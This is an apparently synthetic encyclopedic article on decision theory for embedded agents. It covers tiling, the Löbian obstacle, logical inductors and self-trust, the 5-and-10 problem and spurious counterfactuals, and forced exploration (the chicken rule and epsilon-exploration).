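# Exploration, spurious counterfactuals and self-trust in agents built on logical induction

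## Tiling, logical inductors and how they choose actions

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of some goal. Most formal models place the agent outside the world it acts on, like a player at a chessboard. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties that arise when the agent is instead a physical part of its environment and has to reason about itself. Such an agent may be able to edit its own code or build a new machine to take over its work, and for the theory these are much the same. The agent's successor is whatever program will make its later decisions, either the agent unchanged or a rewrite it chooses.

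A decision rule tiles if an agent following it does not prefer a successor that follows another rule. Many simple rules fail to tile. For example, an agent might prefer 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, but prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. It can predict that on day 30 it will take the smaller sum, which is a mistake by its present preferences. If it can rewrite itself today, it will therefore install a rule that makes it wait. The word "tiling" comes from the image of a repeating pattern. On the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, it describes agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which do the same in turn. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies tiling for the sake of safety. The good properties that designers build into a first version do little good if that version would rather install a successor without them.

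Much of the theory concerns agents that choose actions by estimated utility and get the estimates from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about its own behaviour. Such an agent can keep a false belief about an action as long as it never takes that action. The usual fix is to force the agent to try every action occasionally, but this breaks an argument meant to show that the agent would keep its own decision rule.

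### Agents that act only on proof

Researchers first studied a different kind of agent, which takes an action only after proving that it meets some criterion. Suppose such an agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and is considering a successor of the same kind. It cannot check every future action of the successor in advance, so it has to argue in general terms: the successor will act only on a proof that the action is safe, whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true, and so the action will be safe. But the agent cannot prove the middle step for every claim unless its axioms are inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves φ, then φ", it also proves φ, so an agent that could prove the step for every claim could prove every claim, including false ones. A consistent agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms,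 whose soundness it can prove, but that successor can approve only one with weaker axioms still. This is called the Löbian obstacle.

*Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, a 2014 conference paper, describes the obstacle as a failure to justify "even obviously safe rewrites". It also describes the opposite failure, in which incorrect reasoning lets an agent put off an important task forever. There are partial ways around the obstacle. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, builds on earlier work with Fallenstein to show that certain proof-based agents tile in environments about which they can prove some basic facts. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though Demski and colleagues observe that he offered no positive tiling result for such agents. An agent that accepts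 "very probably safe" does not need to prove its own axioms sound, but it does need probabilities for the right kind of claim, and ordinary probability theory is of little help in providing them.

### Prices for mathematical claims

A program's output is a mathematical fact, however long the program takes to run, so an agent that is unsure what its successor will do is, to that extent, unsure about mathematics. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives an example of the same kind of uncertainty in people: most would assign a probability of about one in ten to any particular value for a digit of π too far out for anyone to compute, although the digit isn't random. The textbook rules of probability forbid that answer, because they require that if one claim implies another, the second be at least as probable as the first. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and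 colleagues, 2016) points out that a true claim about a digit of π follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner who obeyed the rules perfectly would have to be just as sure of the digit as of the sum.

A logical inductor works as a market. Every day it issues a list of prices for the sentences of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents amounts to a probability of 75 percent. A deductive process runs alongside the market, slowly and mechanically publishing theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem whose proof takes at most n characters. The aim is for the prices to predict theorems before the process publishes them.

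A trader is an efficiently computable strategy for betting against these prices. It uses the day number and the history of prices up to that day to place orders to buy and sell shares. "Efficiently computable" means that the time needed to produce the strategy for day n is at most polynomial in n. To value a trader's holdings, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of marking sentences true or false that respects the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far, and they calculate the trader's net worth under each marking. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and markings, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

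A logical inductor is a computable sequence of price lists that no efficiently computable trader exploits. Yuan calls this a weak "no Dutch book" condition. The original condition, an old test of rationality, requires that no bookmaker be able to sell a reasoner a set of bets that is certain to lose, even if the bookmaker knows a theorem that the reasoner does not. The weak version considers only bookmakers who work quickly, and they may win as long as their winnings are limited.

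Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate exploitation with a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day forever, and a trader that buys one share a day. Suppose the sentence is proved on day 10. Until then, some truth assignments consistent with the theorems proved so far make it false, so the trader could lose everything it has spent, which reaches 4.50 dollars on day 9. From day 10 on, each share is worth a dollar under every consistent assignment. By day 1,000 the trader has spent 500 dollars on shares worth 1,000, and its gain keeps growing by 50 cents a day. Because its possible losses are bounded and its gains are not, the trader exploits the market, so the market is not a logical inductor.

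Suppose a slightly different trader starts on day 10 and buys 1 − p shares whenever the price is p. Each share gains 1 − p, so the day's profit is (1 − p)². That is 25 cents at a price of 50 cents and one cent at 90 cents. If this trader cannot exploit the market, its total profit must stay finite, so the daily profit must approach zero and the price must approach one dollar.

*Logical Induction* proves, as its main theorem, that such markets exist. Its algorithm simulates a growing pool of traders, merges their orders into those of one large trader, and searches each day for prices at which the large trader would not trade. The search succeeds because the definition also requires a trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader whose orders could change abruptly would buy at any price under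 50 cents and sell at any other, so it would trade at every price. If a continuous strategy buys at one price and sells at a higher one, there is a price in between where it does neither. Given one such sentence for every day, the inductor's prices for them converge to 50 cents.

All the useful guarantees hold in the limit. For a single sentence, the price approaches a fixed value over the days, and that value is one dollar if the sentence is a theorem and zero if the axioms refute it. This is easy to achieve, since a program could price everything at zero and correct itself as the proofs came in. The stronger guarantees concern sequences of sentences, one for each day. If a fast program can write out a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches one dollar, even if the deductive process won't prove that theorem until long after day n.

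An asymptotic guarantee, written x ≈ y, means that the gap between two daily quantities shrinks to zero as n grows. It doesn't bound the gap on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if all its prices on day 23 are set to zero. An agent that relies on a logical inductor therefore has guarantees about its decisions in the long run, but not about its current decision.

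### Expectations and self-trust

Besides probabilities, an agent needs estimates of quantities, especially the utility it will end up with. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1 that some definition fixes uniquely, such as the output of a long computation. The inductor's expectation of X on day n, written Eₙ(X), is the average price of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on. If the four prices on day 4 are $1.00, $0.80, $0.40 and $0.20, the expectation is 2.40 / 4 = 0.6. The more obvious method, multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding the results, could give a total above 1 early on, when the inductor's prices may not yet reflect that X has only one value.

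An inductor's prices are themselves the output of a program, so the inductor has expectations about them too, including the prices it will issue later. Let m be a day after n, chosen by some reasonably quick rule, and let X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on be an efficiently computable sequence of quantities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ)).

A logical inductor's present estimate of a quantity equals its present expectation of its later estimate, a property called self-trust. An inductor with this property does not expect a quantity to be low while also expecting to rate it high tomorrow. Otherwise, a trader could exploit the foreseeable change. For example, if a share costs 40 cents today and everyone can foresee a price of 60 cents tomorrow, a trader can repeatedly buy today and sell tomorrow at a profit.

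A second version of the theorem picks out particular cases. Choose a weight w between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the prices up to day m, for instance a weight that is zero when the later estimate of Xₙ is at most 0.7 and rises quickly to 1 above that. Then

Eₙ(Xₙ · w) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ) · w).

Dividing both sides by the expected weight shows, roughly, that the inductor's current estimate of Xₙ, given that it will later put Xₙ above 0.7, agrees with the estimate it expects to have in those cases. The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues label "Self-Trust" has the same form. The inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its later putting more than 95 percent on φ, is about 95 percent or higher, even if φ looks unlikely today.

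Self-trust makes logical inductors attractive for tiling because it links an agent's present estimates to its later ones. An agent deciding whether to leave a choice to its later self has to judge, by its present estimates, whether choosing by the later ones will turn out well. The proof-based agent had no similar link between its successor proving a statement and that statement being true.

The theorem does not cover everything an agent would want, because it requires the weight to vary continuously. With a sharp cutoff, trusting the later price can be an error. Let φₙ be the sentence "the price of φₙ on day m will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false by construction, so its probability under that condition should be zero, however high the later price is. The inductor does not make the error of trusting the later price here. But a rule that picks the option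 with the highest estimate also has a sharp cutoff, since a change of a millionth in one price can switch the action. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to "the cases in which I will later choose this action", but only to a smoothed version of those cases.

The guarantee is weaker when the condition is unlikely. It ensures that the gap between the two products in the formula shrinks to zero, but applying it to an estimate under a condition requires dividing by the condition's probability. A gap of 0.001 becomes 0.002 if the condition has probability one half, but it becomes 1, the whole range of possible values, if the condition has probability 0.001. If that probability itself tends to zero, the gap may never close after the division.

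The theorem is also limited to an inductor's trust in itself on a later day, so it doesn't cover a successor that gets its estimates from another source.

### The basic decision rule

Let the agent face one decision a day. On day n it has a short list of possible actions, and its program outputs one of them, Aₙ. A second program stands for the environment and computes a utility Uₙ between 0 and 1, perhaps by simulating the agent along the way. Both Aₙ and Uₙ are results of computations, so the inductor has prices for claims about them. The basic rule is to estimate, for each action a on the list, the utility given that the agent takes a, and then to take the action with the highest estimate. The estimate is a conditional expectation:

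Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a) = Eₙ(Uₙ · 1(Aₙ = a)) / Pₙ(Aₙ = a).

Here Pₙ is the inductor's price on day n, and 1(Aₙ = a) is 1 if the agent takes a and 0 otherwise. The numerator counts utility only where the agent takes a, and dividing by the probability of a scales the result up to what it would be if a were certain. Suppose the inductor assigns probability 0.6 to the agent going left and 0.4 to it going right, and the numerators are 0.42 and 0.20. The estimates are then 0.42 / 0.6 = 0.7 for left and 0.20 / 0.4 = 0.5 for right, so the agent goes left.

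The agent can use probabilities for its own action to decide on that action without circularity, because the prices for day n come from a finite computation that it can finish before it acts, and standard techniques let a program refer to its own source code. The weak point is that the calculation divides by the action's probability.

When the price of "Aₙ = a" is zero, the quotient is undefined. To make their theorems easier to state and prove, Garrabrant and colleagues adopt the convention that every sentence has conditional probability 1 given a sentence of price zero, and they say readers may ignore such cases. An agent could not use this convention to choose actions. It would give "Uₙ > 0", "Uₙ > 1/n" and all the rest a conditional price of one dollar, so any action the inductor had ruled out would get the highest possible estimate, and the rule would favour it regardless of its results.

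When the probability of ψ is close to zero, the quotient that defines the probability of φ given ψ exists but can be very inaccurate. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an inductor that has not yet learned, by day 17, how the word "and" connects two particular sentences. It might price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ alone at one cent, which would make the probability of the conjunction given ψ 1,200 percent. They cap the figure at 1, which makes it a possible probability but no more accurate. Much smaller errors also matter. If an action has probability 0.01, an error of 0.005 in the numerator moves the estimate by 0.5, enough to reverse most choices.

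For some conditions, this problem goes away with time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices conditional on a fixed sentence ψ form a logical inductor for the original axioms with ψ added. This is reassuring as long as ψ is consistent with the axioms. But the agent's action on day n is determined by computation, so for every action a it does not take, the axioms refute "Aₙ = a". Adding that sentence makes the theory contradictory, and anything follows from a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues say a good reasoner should give sensible answers to "counterpossible" questions, about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, and they call their algorithm's performance on such questions "interesting but unclear".

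The basic rule requires the agent to predict, for every action it doesn't take, what would happen if it did. In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent takes five dollars because it is wrongly convinced that taking ten would leave it worse off, and nothing corrects the error. Exploration is meant to improve these predictions by keeping the probability of every action above zero.

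## Spurious counterfactuals: false beliefs about actions never taken

The basic rule compares estimates for every action, but the agent's experience tests only the estimate for the action it takes. An agent that goes left because it rates left at 0.7 learns what going left was worth but nothing about going right. In this literature, a counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if the agent took an action that it does not take. A spurious counterfactual is a false belief about the result of an action that persists because it stops the agent from taking that action.

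The agent's own history can't show that a belief about an untaken action is false, because it contains no case of that action. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) provides a standard for judging such beliefs by considering only environments in which any two programs that take the same action receive the same utility. In a fair environment like this, an outside observer can check the belief by replacing the agent with a program that does take the action and seeing what utility it receives.

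Most false beliefs about actions either correct themselves or do no harm. Suppose left is worth 0.5 and right is worth 0.3. If the agent rates right at 0.9, it goes right, gets 0.3 and has evidence against its estimate. If it rates right at 0.1, the error persists but does no harm, because the agent goes left, as it would with the correct estimate. But if right is worth 1 and the agent still rates it at 0.1, it goes left every day, gives up half of the available utility and sees nothing that contradicts its expectations. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people also hold absurd beliefs about options they won't take. Someone about to pick up a ten-dollar bill might think "I'd have to be blind" to take a five instead, and still chooses well. A formal agent can hold an equally absurd belief about taking the ten, and so take the five.

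Spurious beliefs are also a different problem from the instability caused by dividing by a tiny probability. Instability magnifies small errors in either direction, and an error that makes an untried action look good leads the agent to try it. A spurious belief can be stable, and the division behind it can be exact. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that almost always takes the worse of two actions and takes the better one only if cosmic rays have hit its circuits. If it takes the better action, then it is damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset. Say the better action is worth 10, the worse is worth 5 and the reset costs 8. The conditional expectation for the better action is then 2, so the agent keeps taking the worse one. When a ray does strike, the result confirms the estimate. The estimate is accurate for the cases in which the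 agent takes the action, but wrong about what the action would bring to an undamaged agent.

If an action's probability is exactly zero, the agent needs a further assumption to estimate what would follow from it. In the framework of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an agent that considers an action its own policy gives zero probability concludes that it is in a universe other than the real one. Its expectations about the action then depend on how its prior probabilities are spread over those other universes.

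### An agent that searches for proofs

The standard example is the 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an informal version of the faulty reasoning. The agent reasons that it optimizes for money, so if it chose the five, the five would have to be more money than the ten, and therefore it should choose the five. Löb's theorem turns a very similar argument into a valid proof.

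Demski and Garrabrant write the problem as two short programs that can refer to each other's source code. The universe program runs the agent and pays out whatever the agent picks. The agent program spends a long, fixed time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent outputs 5, the utility is x, and if the agent outputs 10, the utility is y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it outputs 5, and otherwise it outputs 10. Since $10 is worth more than $5, one would expect the agent to find no such proof and output 10.

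Let P be the sentence "if the agent outputs 5, the utility is 5, and if the agent outputs 10, the utility is 0". The argument is as follows.

1. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves P.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of P. Since 5 is greater than 0, it outputs 5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not output 10. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition is true whatever comes after the "then", so the second half of P is true as well.
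5. Therefore, if Peano arithmetic proves P, then P. Steps 1 to 4 only trace what two short programs do, so Peano arithmetic can carry them out itself. It proves the sentence "if Peano arithmetic proves P, then P".
6. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Step 1 was only a supposition, but step 6 establishes it. The argument is valid, and P is true. The agent goes wrong by treating the second half of P as a forecast of what it would get for taking the ten, when that half is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten. More thinking won't help, because the agent's proofs are already correct.

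Vladimir Slepnev built a concrete agent that fails in this way, crediting Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes the agent. UDT, or updateless decision theory, is a proposed rule that Slepnev and others modelled with proof-searching agents. In the example, a separate program gives the agent a proof that some action is best, and the agent takes that action if the proof is valid. Slepnev writes this program to search for a proof of a sentence much like P, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. The agent then takes an action worth 5 when it could have had 10, even though its proof checker worked perfectly. Slepnev concludes that guaranteeing valid arguments is not enough, because valid arguments can lead such an agent to arbitrary actions.

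An agent may fall into this even if its design isn't rigged. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", since their agent needs a proof to take the five but takes the ten by default. A less biased agent would look for any proof that gives a utility for each action, trying short proofs first. In the simple universe it takes the ten, because the correct proof is very short. But Slepnev notes that this depends on how simple the universe is. If the universe runs a long computation before paying out the ten, the correct proof gets longer, because it has to follow that computation. The spurious proof can skip the computation, since in that proof the agent never reaches that branch. The agent may therefore find the spurious proof first.

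Benson-Tilsen works out exactly when the failure occurs for one class of agents. His agent has an oracle that tells it whether any given sentence is provable. For each action, it goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and stores the first one for which "if I take this action, I get this utility" is provable. Then it takes the action with the highest stored utility. He proves that its choice depends only on the true utilities and the first value it tests for each action. In the two-bill problem, if ties go to the ten, the agent takes the five exactly when the first value it tests for the ten is below 5 and also below the first value it tests for the five. For example, an agent that tests 0 first for the ten and 5 first for the five takes the five, while one that tests 10 first for the ten takes the ten. The agent with the bad order fails even though it can settle every question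 of provability, so the failure isn't due to limited computing power. Benson-Tilsen traces it to the agent's knowledge of its own search order, which the agent needs to get from "a proof exists" to "I will find that proof before any other that matters".

Some proof-based agents avoid this problem. Fallenstein observes in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that an agent of the kind that faces the Löbian obstacle needs a proof only about the action it actually takes. The "if" sentence it proves therefore has a true condition and cannot hold vacuously. An agent that accepts any action with a proven utility of at least 7 is safe for the same reason. The problem returns when the agent has to compare actions. Fallenstein considers an agent that has a fallback option and leaves it only for an action that it proves to be better. If the fallback is the ten, the agent can still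 prove that the ten yields 1 and the five yields 5, and take the five. An agent that wants to do better than a fixed threshold must evaluate the options it rejects, so this way of avoiding the problem is of little use to it.

The proof-based agent's spurious counterfactuals come from using the "if" of logic in place of the "if" of "what would happen if". A reader's reply to *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* says that researchers made this substitution so that they could reuse proof-based systems, that the resulting limits are unsurprising, and that a different formalism could avoid the bug without much difficulty. The obvious replacement is a conditional probability, which does not become true merely because its condition is false. Benson-Tilsen already expected difficulties there, because a well-informed agent may give probability zero to the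 actions it won't take, but he hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty might help. Logical induction is such a theory, and the 5-and-10 problem comes back in it without any use of the logical "if".

### An agent that uses a logical inductor

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, restates the problem for an agent that follows the basic rule. On each day n the agent outputs Aₙ, which is 5 or 10, and its utility is Uₙ = Aₙ / 10. The five is thus worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. The agent outputs 5 if

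Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10)

and outputs 10 otherwise. One would hope to prove that Aₙ converges to 10. Garrabrant shows that this is false in general, because there is a logical inductor for which Aₙ converges to 5.

He starts from a construction like the one in *Logical Induction* and gives one trader in the simulated pool most of the initial money. This trader spends everything on conditional contracts, which are bets that are cancelled if their condition turns out false. A trader can build one out of ordinary shares. Let r be the current estimate Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10). The trader buys a bundle of shares that pays Uₙ if the agent takes the ten and nothing otherwise, and it sells r shares of "Aₙ = 10". The bundle costs Eₙ(Uₙ · 1(Aₙ = 10)) and the sale brings in r · Pₙ(Aₙ = 10). These are equal by the definition of the conditional expectation, so the contract costs nothing to enter. If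 the agent takes the ten, buying the contract gains Uₙ − r and selling it gains r − Uₙ. If the agent takes the five, both parts are worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses.

The wealthy trader uses such contracts to hold the estimate for the five near 0.5 and the estimate for the ten near 0. The agent therefore takes the five. Its utility is 0.5, so the contracts on the five, priced at 0.5, gain and lose nothing. The contracts on the ten are void. The trader loses no money and does the same thing the next day.

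Better-informed traders cannot stop it. Suppose the wealthy trader has 99 dollars, all the others together have one dollar, and nobody may stake more than they have. The others know that the ten is worth 1, so they want to buy contracts on it. At a price of one cent, a buyer risks one cent per contract, while the seller risks 99 cents, because the contract would be worth a full dollar if the agent took the ten. The others can buy 100 contracts with their dollar, and the wealthy trader's 99 dollars exactly cover the sale. The price can stay at one cent, and at the end of the day the contracts are void, so the others earn nothing for being right. On most questions, a trader with false beliefs loses money to traders with true ones, and its influence on the price shrinks. Here the agent never takes the ten, so bets on it never pay anyone and the inductor cannot learn from them.

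On day n, the published theorems do not yet settle which bill the agent takes, so there are still truth assignments under which it takes the ten and the wealthy trader loses its whole stake. Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process works out Aₙ and Uₙ by the next day, which rules out those assignments and frees the trader's money. If the process is slower, he applies the same argument to a sequence of days on which the answers do arrive in time.

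The resulting market is still a logical inductor, because no trader can profit from a contract that is always void. The false estimate is a more serious flaw than the one-day errors the definition also allows, because it lasts forever and determines what the agent does.

A logical inductor can be nearly certain of the sentence "if Aₙ = 10, then Uₙ = 1" and still give Uₙ = 1 a low probability conditional on Aₙ = 10. The sentence follows at once from the definition of Uₙ for every n, so the inductor's prices for this sequence of theorems must approach one dollar. Suppose the price of "Aₙ = 10" is 0.001, and only 0.00001 of that falls on cases in which Uₙ is 1. The "if" sentence is false only when the agent takes the ten and gets something else, which has probability 0.00099, so its price is 0.99901. But the probability that Uₙ is 1, given that the agent takes the ten, is 0.00001 / 0.001, or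 one percent. As the price of "Aₙ = 10" falls towards zero, the price of the "if" sentence rises towards one, and the conditional probability can stay at one percent.

Checking the agent's forecasts against its results would not expose the problem either, because the agent expects 0.5 and gets 0.5. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), which develops a different account of rational choice, requires that an agent not overestimate the rewards of what it chooses. That requirement alone "does not constrain choice at all", so the theory also requires the agent to test rival hypotheses.

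### Replies to the construction

Garrabrant's result shows that a bad inductor exists, but not that every inductor, or a typical one, would mislead the agent. The construction simply assumes that the troublesome trader is wealthy. In the comments on Garrabrant's post, William_S asks whether this trader represents the basic difficulty or whether the rule can fail in other ways. Sam Eisenstat answers that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often fall back on something like worst-case analysis, such as an adversarial trader with enough money. He expects problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but calls that a difficult question. The result therefore gives less reason to worry about ordinary inductors than to distrust the definition of a logical inductor, which doesn't rule out the wealthy trader. Any proof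 that the agent ends up taking the ten would have to rule out that trader.

Eisenstat also says that this particular example has a solution. It requires a propositionally consistent inductor, meaning one whose prices obey the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not" on each day and not only in the limit. The inductor must also give probability 1 to everything already proved. Once "if Aₙ = 10, then Uₙ = 1" has a proof, "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ is not 1" must have probability exactly zero. All of the probability p of taking the ten then falls on cases in which the utility is 1, so the estimate for the ten is p / p = 1 for any p above zero. The wealthy trader can no longer shift this estimate. The estimate for the five is 0.5 by the same reasoning, so the agent takes the ten.

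The repair works because the agent can prove what each action leads to. Eisenstat regards the example as an illustration, and says the aim is to handle problems where the agent lacks the computing power to prove such statements and must generalise from experience. Suppose the utility of the second action comes from a simulation that always returns 1, but the agent can't finish the simulation in time and no short proof predicts the result. Then "the agent takes this action and gets 0" is consistent with everything proved so far, so a consistent inductor may put almost all of the action's probability there. The evidence to correct this would come from earlier days on which the agent took the action, and there are none. Another commenter, cousin_it, argues that agents with a halting oracle can manage without special repairs, so the obstacle seems to lie in the approximation and not in the thing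 being approximated. Eisenstat would welcome more ideas from the proof-based setting, but he thinks learning from experience is a different kind of problem and will need new ideas.

William_S's own proposal is that whenever the agent faces a decision, the inductor would add traders with enough money to bet on every action and keep each action's price at or above some small epsilon. The agent would then always start out thinking it might take any of the actions, and he hoped that this would make the troublesome trader lose its money. Unlike forced exploration, this would not require the agent ever to take the avoided action.

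The proposal addresses the instability but not the false belief. With a minimum price of 0.05, the inductor divides by at least 0.05, so small errors no longer grow out of control. But the wealthy trader can hold the numerator at 0.0005, which gives an estimate of 0.01 for the ten, and the agent still takes the five. Eisenstat answers that the trader loses nothing, because the contracts on the ten are void whenever the agent doesn't take it, whatever probability the market gave to its doing so. A minimum price would also create a new fault. If shares of "Aₙ = 10" always cost at least five cents and the agent never takes the ten, a trader can sell one share a day and keep the five cents each time. Its gains are unlimited and its risk is small, so the market is no longer a logical inductor.

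Eisenstat concludes that the wealthy trader can lose money only if the agent sometimes takes the ten. The most direct way to ensure this is epsilon-exploration, a clause that makes the agent take every action with some minimum frequency.

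## Forced exploration: what it repairs and what it costs

Forced exploration began as a repair for agents that search for proofs. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) has the agent "play chicken with the universe" by immediately taking any action it can prove it will not take. This is now usually called the chicken rule. Vladimir Nesov, who came up with it, first phrased it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

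Slepnev's agent uses a formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, and an oracle that determines what the system can prove. It decides as follows.

1. If the system proves that the agent will not take action a, take a.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a utility u for which the system proves "if the agent takes a, the utility is u".
3. Take the action with the highest u.

In the 5-and-10 problem, Peano arithmetic can prove "if the agent outputs 10, the utility is 10" from the universe program alone. Suppose it also proved the spurious claim "if the agent outputs 10, the utility is 0". Both claims can hold only if the agent does not output 10, so Peano arithmetic would prove that too. But then the chicken rule would make the agent output 10, and Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. So if Peano arithmetic proves only truths, it does not prove the spurious claim, and the agent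 finds the correct value for each bill and takes the ten. The earlier argument from Löb's theorem fails because a proof of the sentence P would now make the agent take the ten, which would make P false.

As long as the system proves only true statements, the agent never has to act on the chicken rule. But the system can't prove that it proves only true statements, so it can't rule out any of the agent's actions. As a result, no "if" sentence about an action becomes provable merely because the agent provably avoids that action.

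Benson-Tilsen proves that his agents, which test possible utilities in a fixed order, can guarantee the best outcome only by starting, for every action, with a value at least as high as any available utility. This amounts to the chicken rule. If the agent could prove that it won't take an action, it could also prove that the action brings this top value, and it would then take an action it had proved to bring that value. He still finds the rule unsatisfying, because the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge".

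The chicken rule also needs provable utilities. Slepnev's agent can't choose an action if the system can't prove what some action leads to, and agents built on logical induction have to handle those cases. The closest analogue for them would be to take any action whose probability is zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one earlier framework for probabilities of logical sentences, this might raise the probability only to an infinitesimal. An agent that has to divide by that probability needs to take any action whose probability falls below some threshold above zero.

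### An agent that acts against its own predictions

Garrabrant adds such a threshold, ε, to the agent that the wealthy trader misled. On day n the new agent goes down this list and acts on the first line that applies:

- output 5 if Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) < ε
- output 10 if Pₙ(Aₙ = 10) < ε
- output 5 if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10)
- output 10 otherwise.

If the inductor is too sure that the agent won't take a bill, the agent takes that bill. Otherwise it follows the basic rule.

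Suppose ε is 0.01 and the estimates favour the ten. The agent then takes the five exactly when the price of "Aₙ = 5" is below one cent. If the price were a fifth of a cent, the agent would take the five and each share would pay a dollar, so buyers would gain 99.8 cents a share. If the price were three cents, the agent would take the ten and sellers would keep the three cents. Traders who learn this pattern push the price up when it is below one cent and down when it is above. The price therefore converges to one cent, just as the prices of Garrabrant and colleagues' sentences, which are true exactly when their own price is below 50 cents, converge to 50 cents.

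The price ends up so close to one cent that no efficient trader can tell which side of one cent it will fall on, and this also fixes how often the agent explores. If the agent took the five on two percent of rounds, a trader buying one share a round would pay about 10 dollars over a thousand rounds and receive 20. If it took the five on half a percent of rounds, a seller would collect about 10 dollars and pay out 5. Neither trader can keep profiting without limit, so the frequency has to be about one percent.

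The agent's exploration is deterministic but looks random to any efficient trader. If the wealthy trader could predict when the agent would explore, it could stay out of the market on those rounds and keep its false price on all the others.

In the earlier example, the other traders spent their one dollar on 100 contracts on the ten at one cent each, and the wealthy trader's 99 dollars covered the sale. Those contracts were always void, but with forced exploration the agent takes the ten on about one round in a hundred, whatever the estimates are. On the first such round, each contract gains 99 cents and the wealthy trader loses all its money.

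Suppose the others are more cautious and stake only half their money. They buy 50 contracts and gain 49.50 dollars, which leaves the wealthy trader with 49.50 and the others with 50.50. If they stake half again, the trader can no longer hold the price at one cent. Even if it stakes everything it has left, the lowest price it can hold is about 34 cents. That is still below the 50 cents at which the market values the five, so the agent still prefers the five, but the trader loses all its remaining money the next time the agent explores the ten.

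The estimate for the ten then rises towards 1, and the agent takes the ten except when it explores the five. Garrabrant states without proof that the lower density of taking the five is at most ε, so the share of fives among the first n rounds keeps returning to about ε or less, though it may rise higher in between. If a fast program can work out each action before the inductor has to predict the next one, a stronger theorem in *Logical Induction* rules out lasting swings like these. Garrabrant's result holds for a problem in which the payoff depends only on the bill taken. If something in the environment predicts the agent, exploration can mislead the agent.

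### How much exploration is enough

A constant exploration rate ε limits how close the agent can get to optimal behaviour, so it would be better to let the rate fall over time, though not too fast. Suppose a trader buys one conditional contract on an action every round. It gains the utility minus the estimate whenever the agent takes the action, and nothing otherwise. If the estimate is always 0.2 too low, the trader gains 0.2 each time. If the agent takes the action infinitely often, these gains grow without limit, so a logical inductor cannot make this error forever. If the agent takes the action only five times, the gains stop at one dollar, and the definition of a logical inductor permits the error from then on.

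The expected number of times the agent takes an action is the sum of the action's probabilities over the rounds, so this sum has to grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues impose the same condition in their theorems on unbiased estimates, which give each round a weight between 0 and 1 and concern the weighted average of the inductor's errors. The total weight must be infinite, because otherwise a single early error could keep the average away from zero forever.

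*Density zero exploration*, a post that develops an idea of Garrabrant's, compares several exploration rates. An agent that explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ on round n will explore only once on average, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. A trader with enough money can survive that and keep a good action looking bad. If the agent instead explores with probability 1/n, the expected number of explorations after n rounds is about ln n + 0.58, which grows without bound. The trader eventually loses its money, and the share of rounds the agent spends exploring still shrinks to zero.

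The rate 1/n can be too low if some rounds matter more than others. Suppose the important decisions fall on rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. On the kth of these the agent explores with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so a malicious trader that bets only on those rounds is again safe. The post's solution is to assign a positive weight to every infinite set of rounds that a fast program can pick out, with the weights adding up to at most 1. On the kth member of a set with weight w, the agent explores with probability at least w/k. If the powers of two have weight 0.1, the agent explores on round 1,048,576, the twentieth of them, with probability at least 0.005 instead of about one in a million. The overall rate still tends to zero, but it may do so very slowly because some sets have their first members very late.

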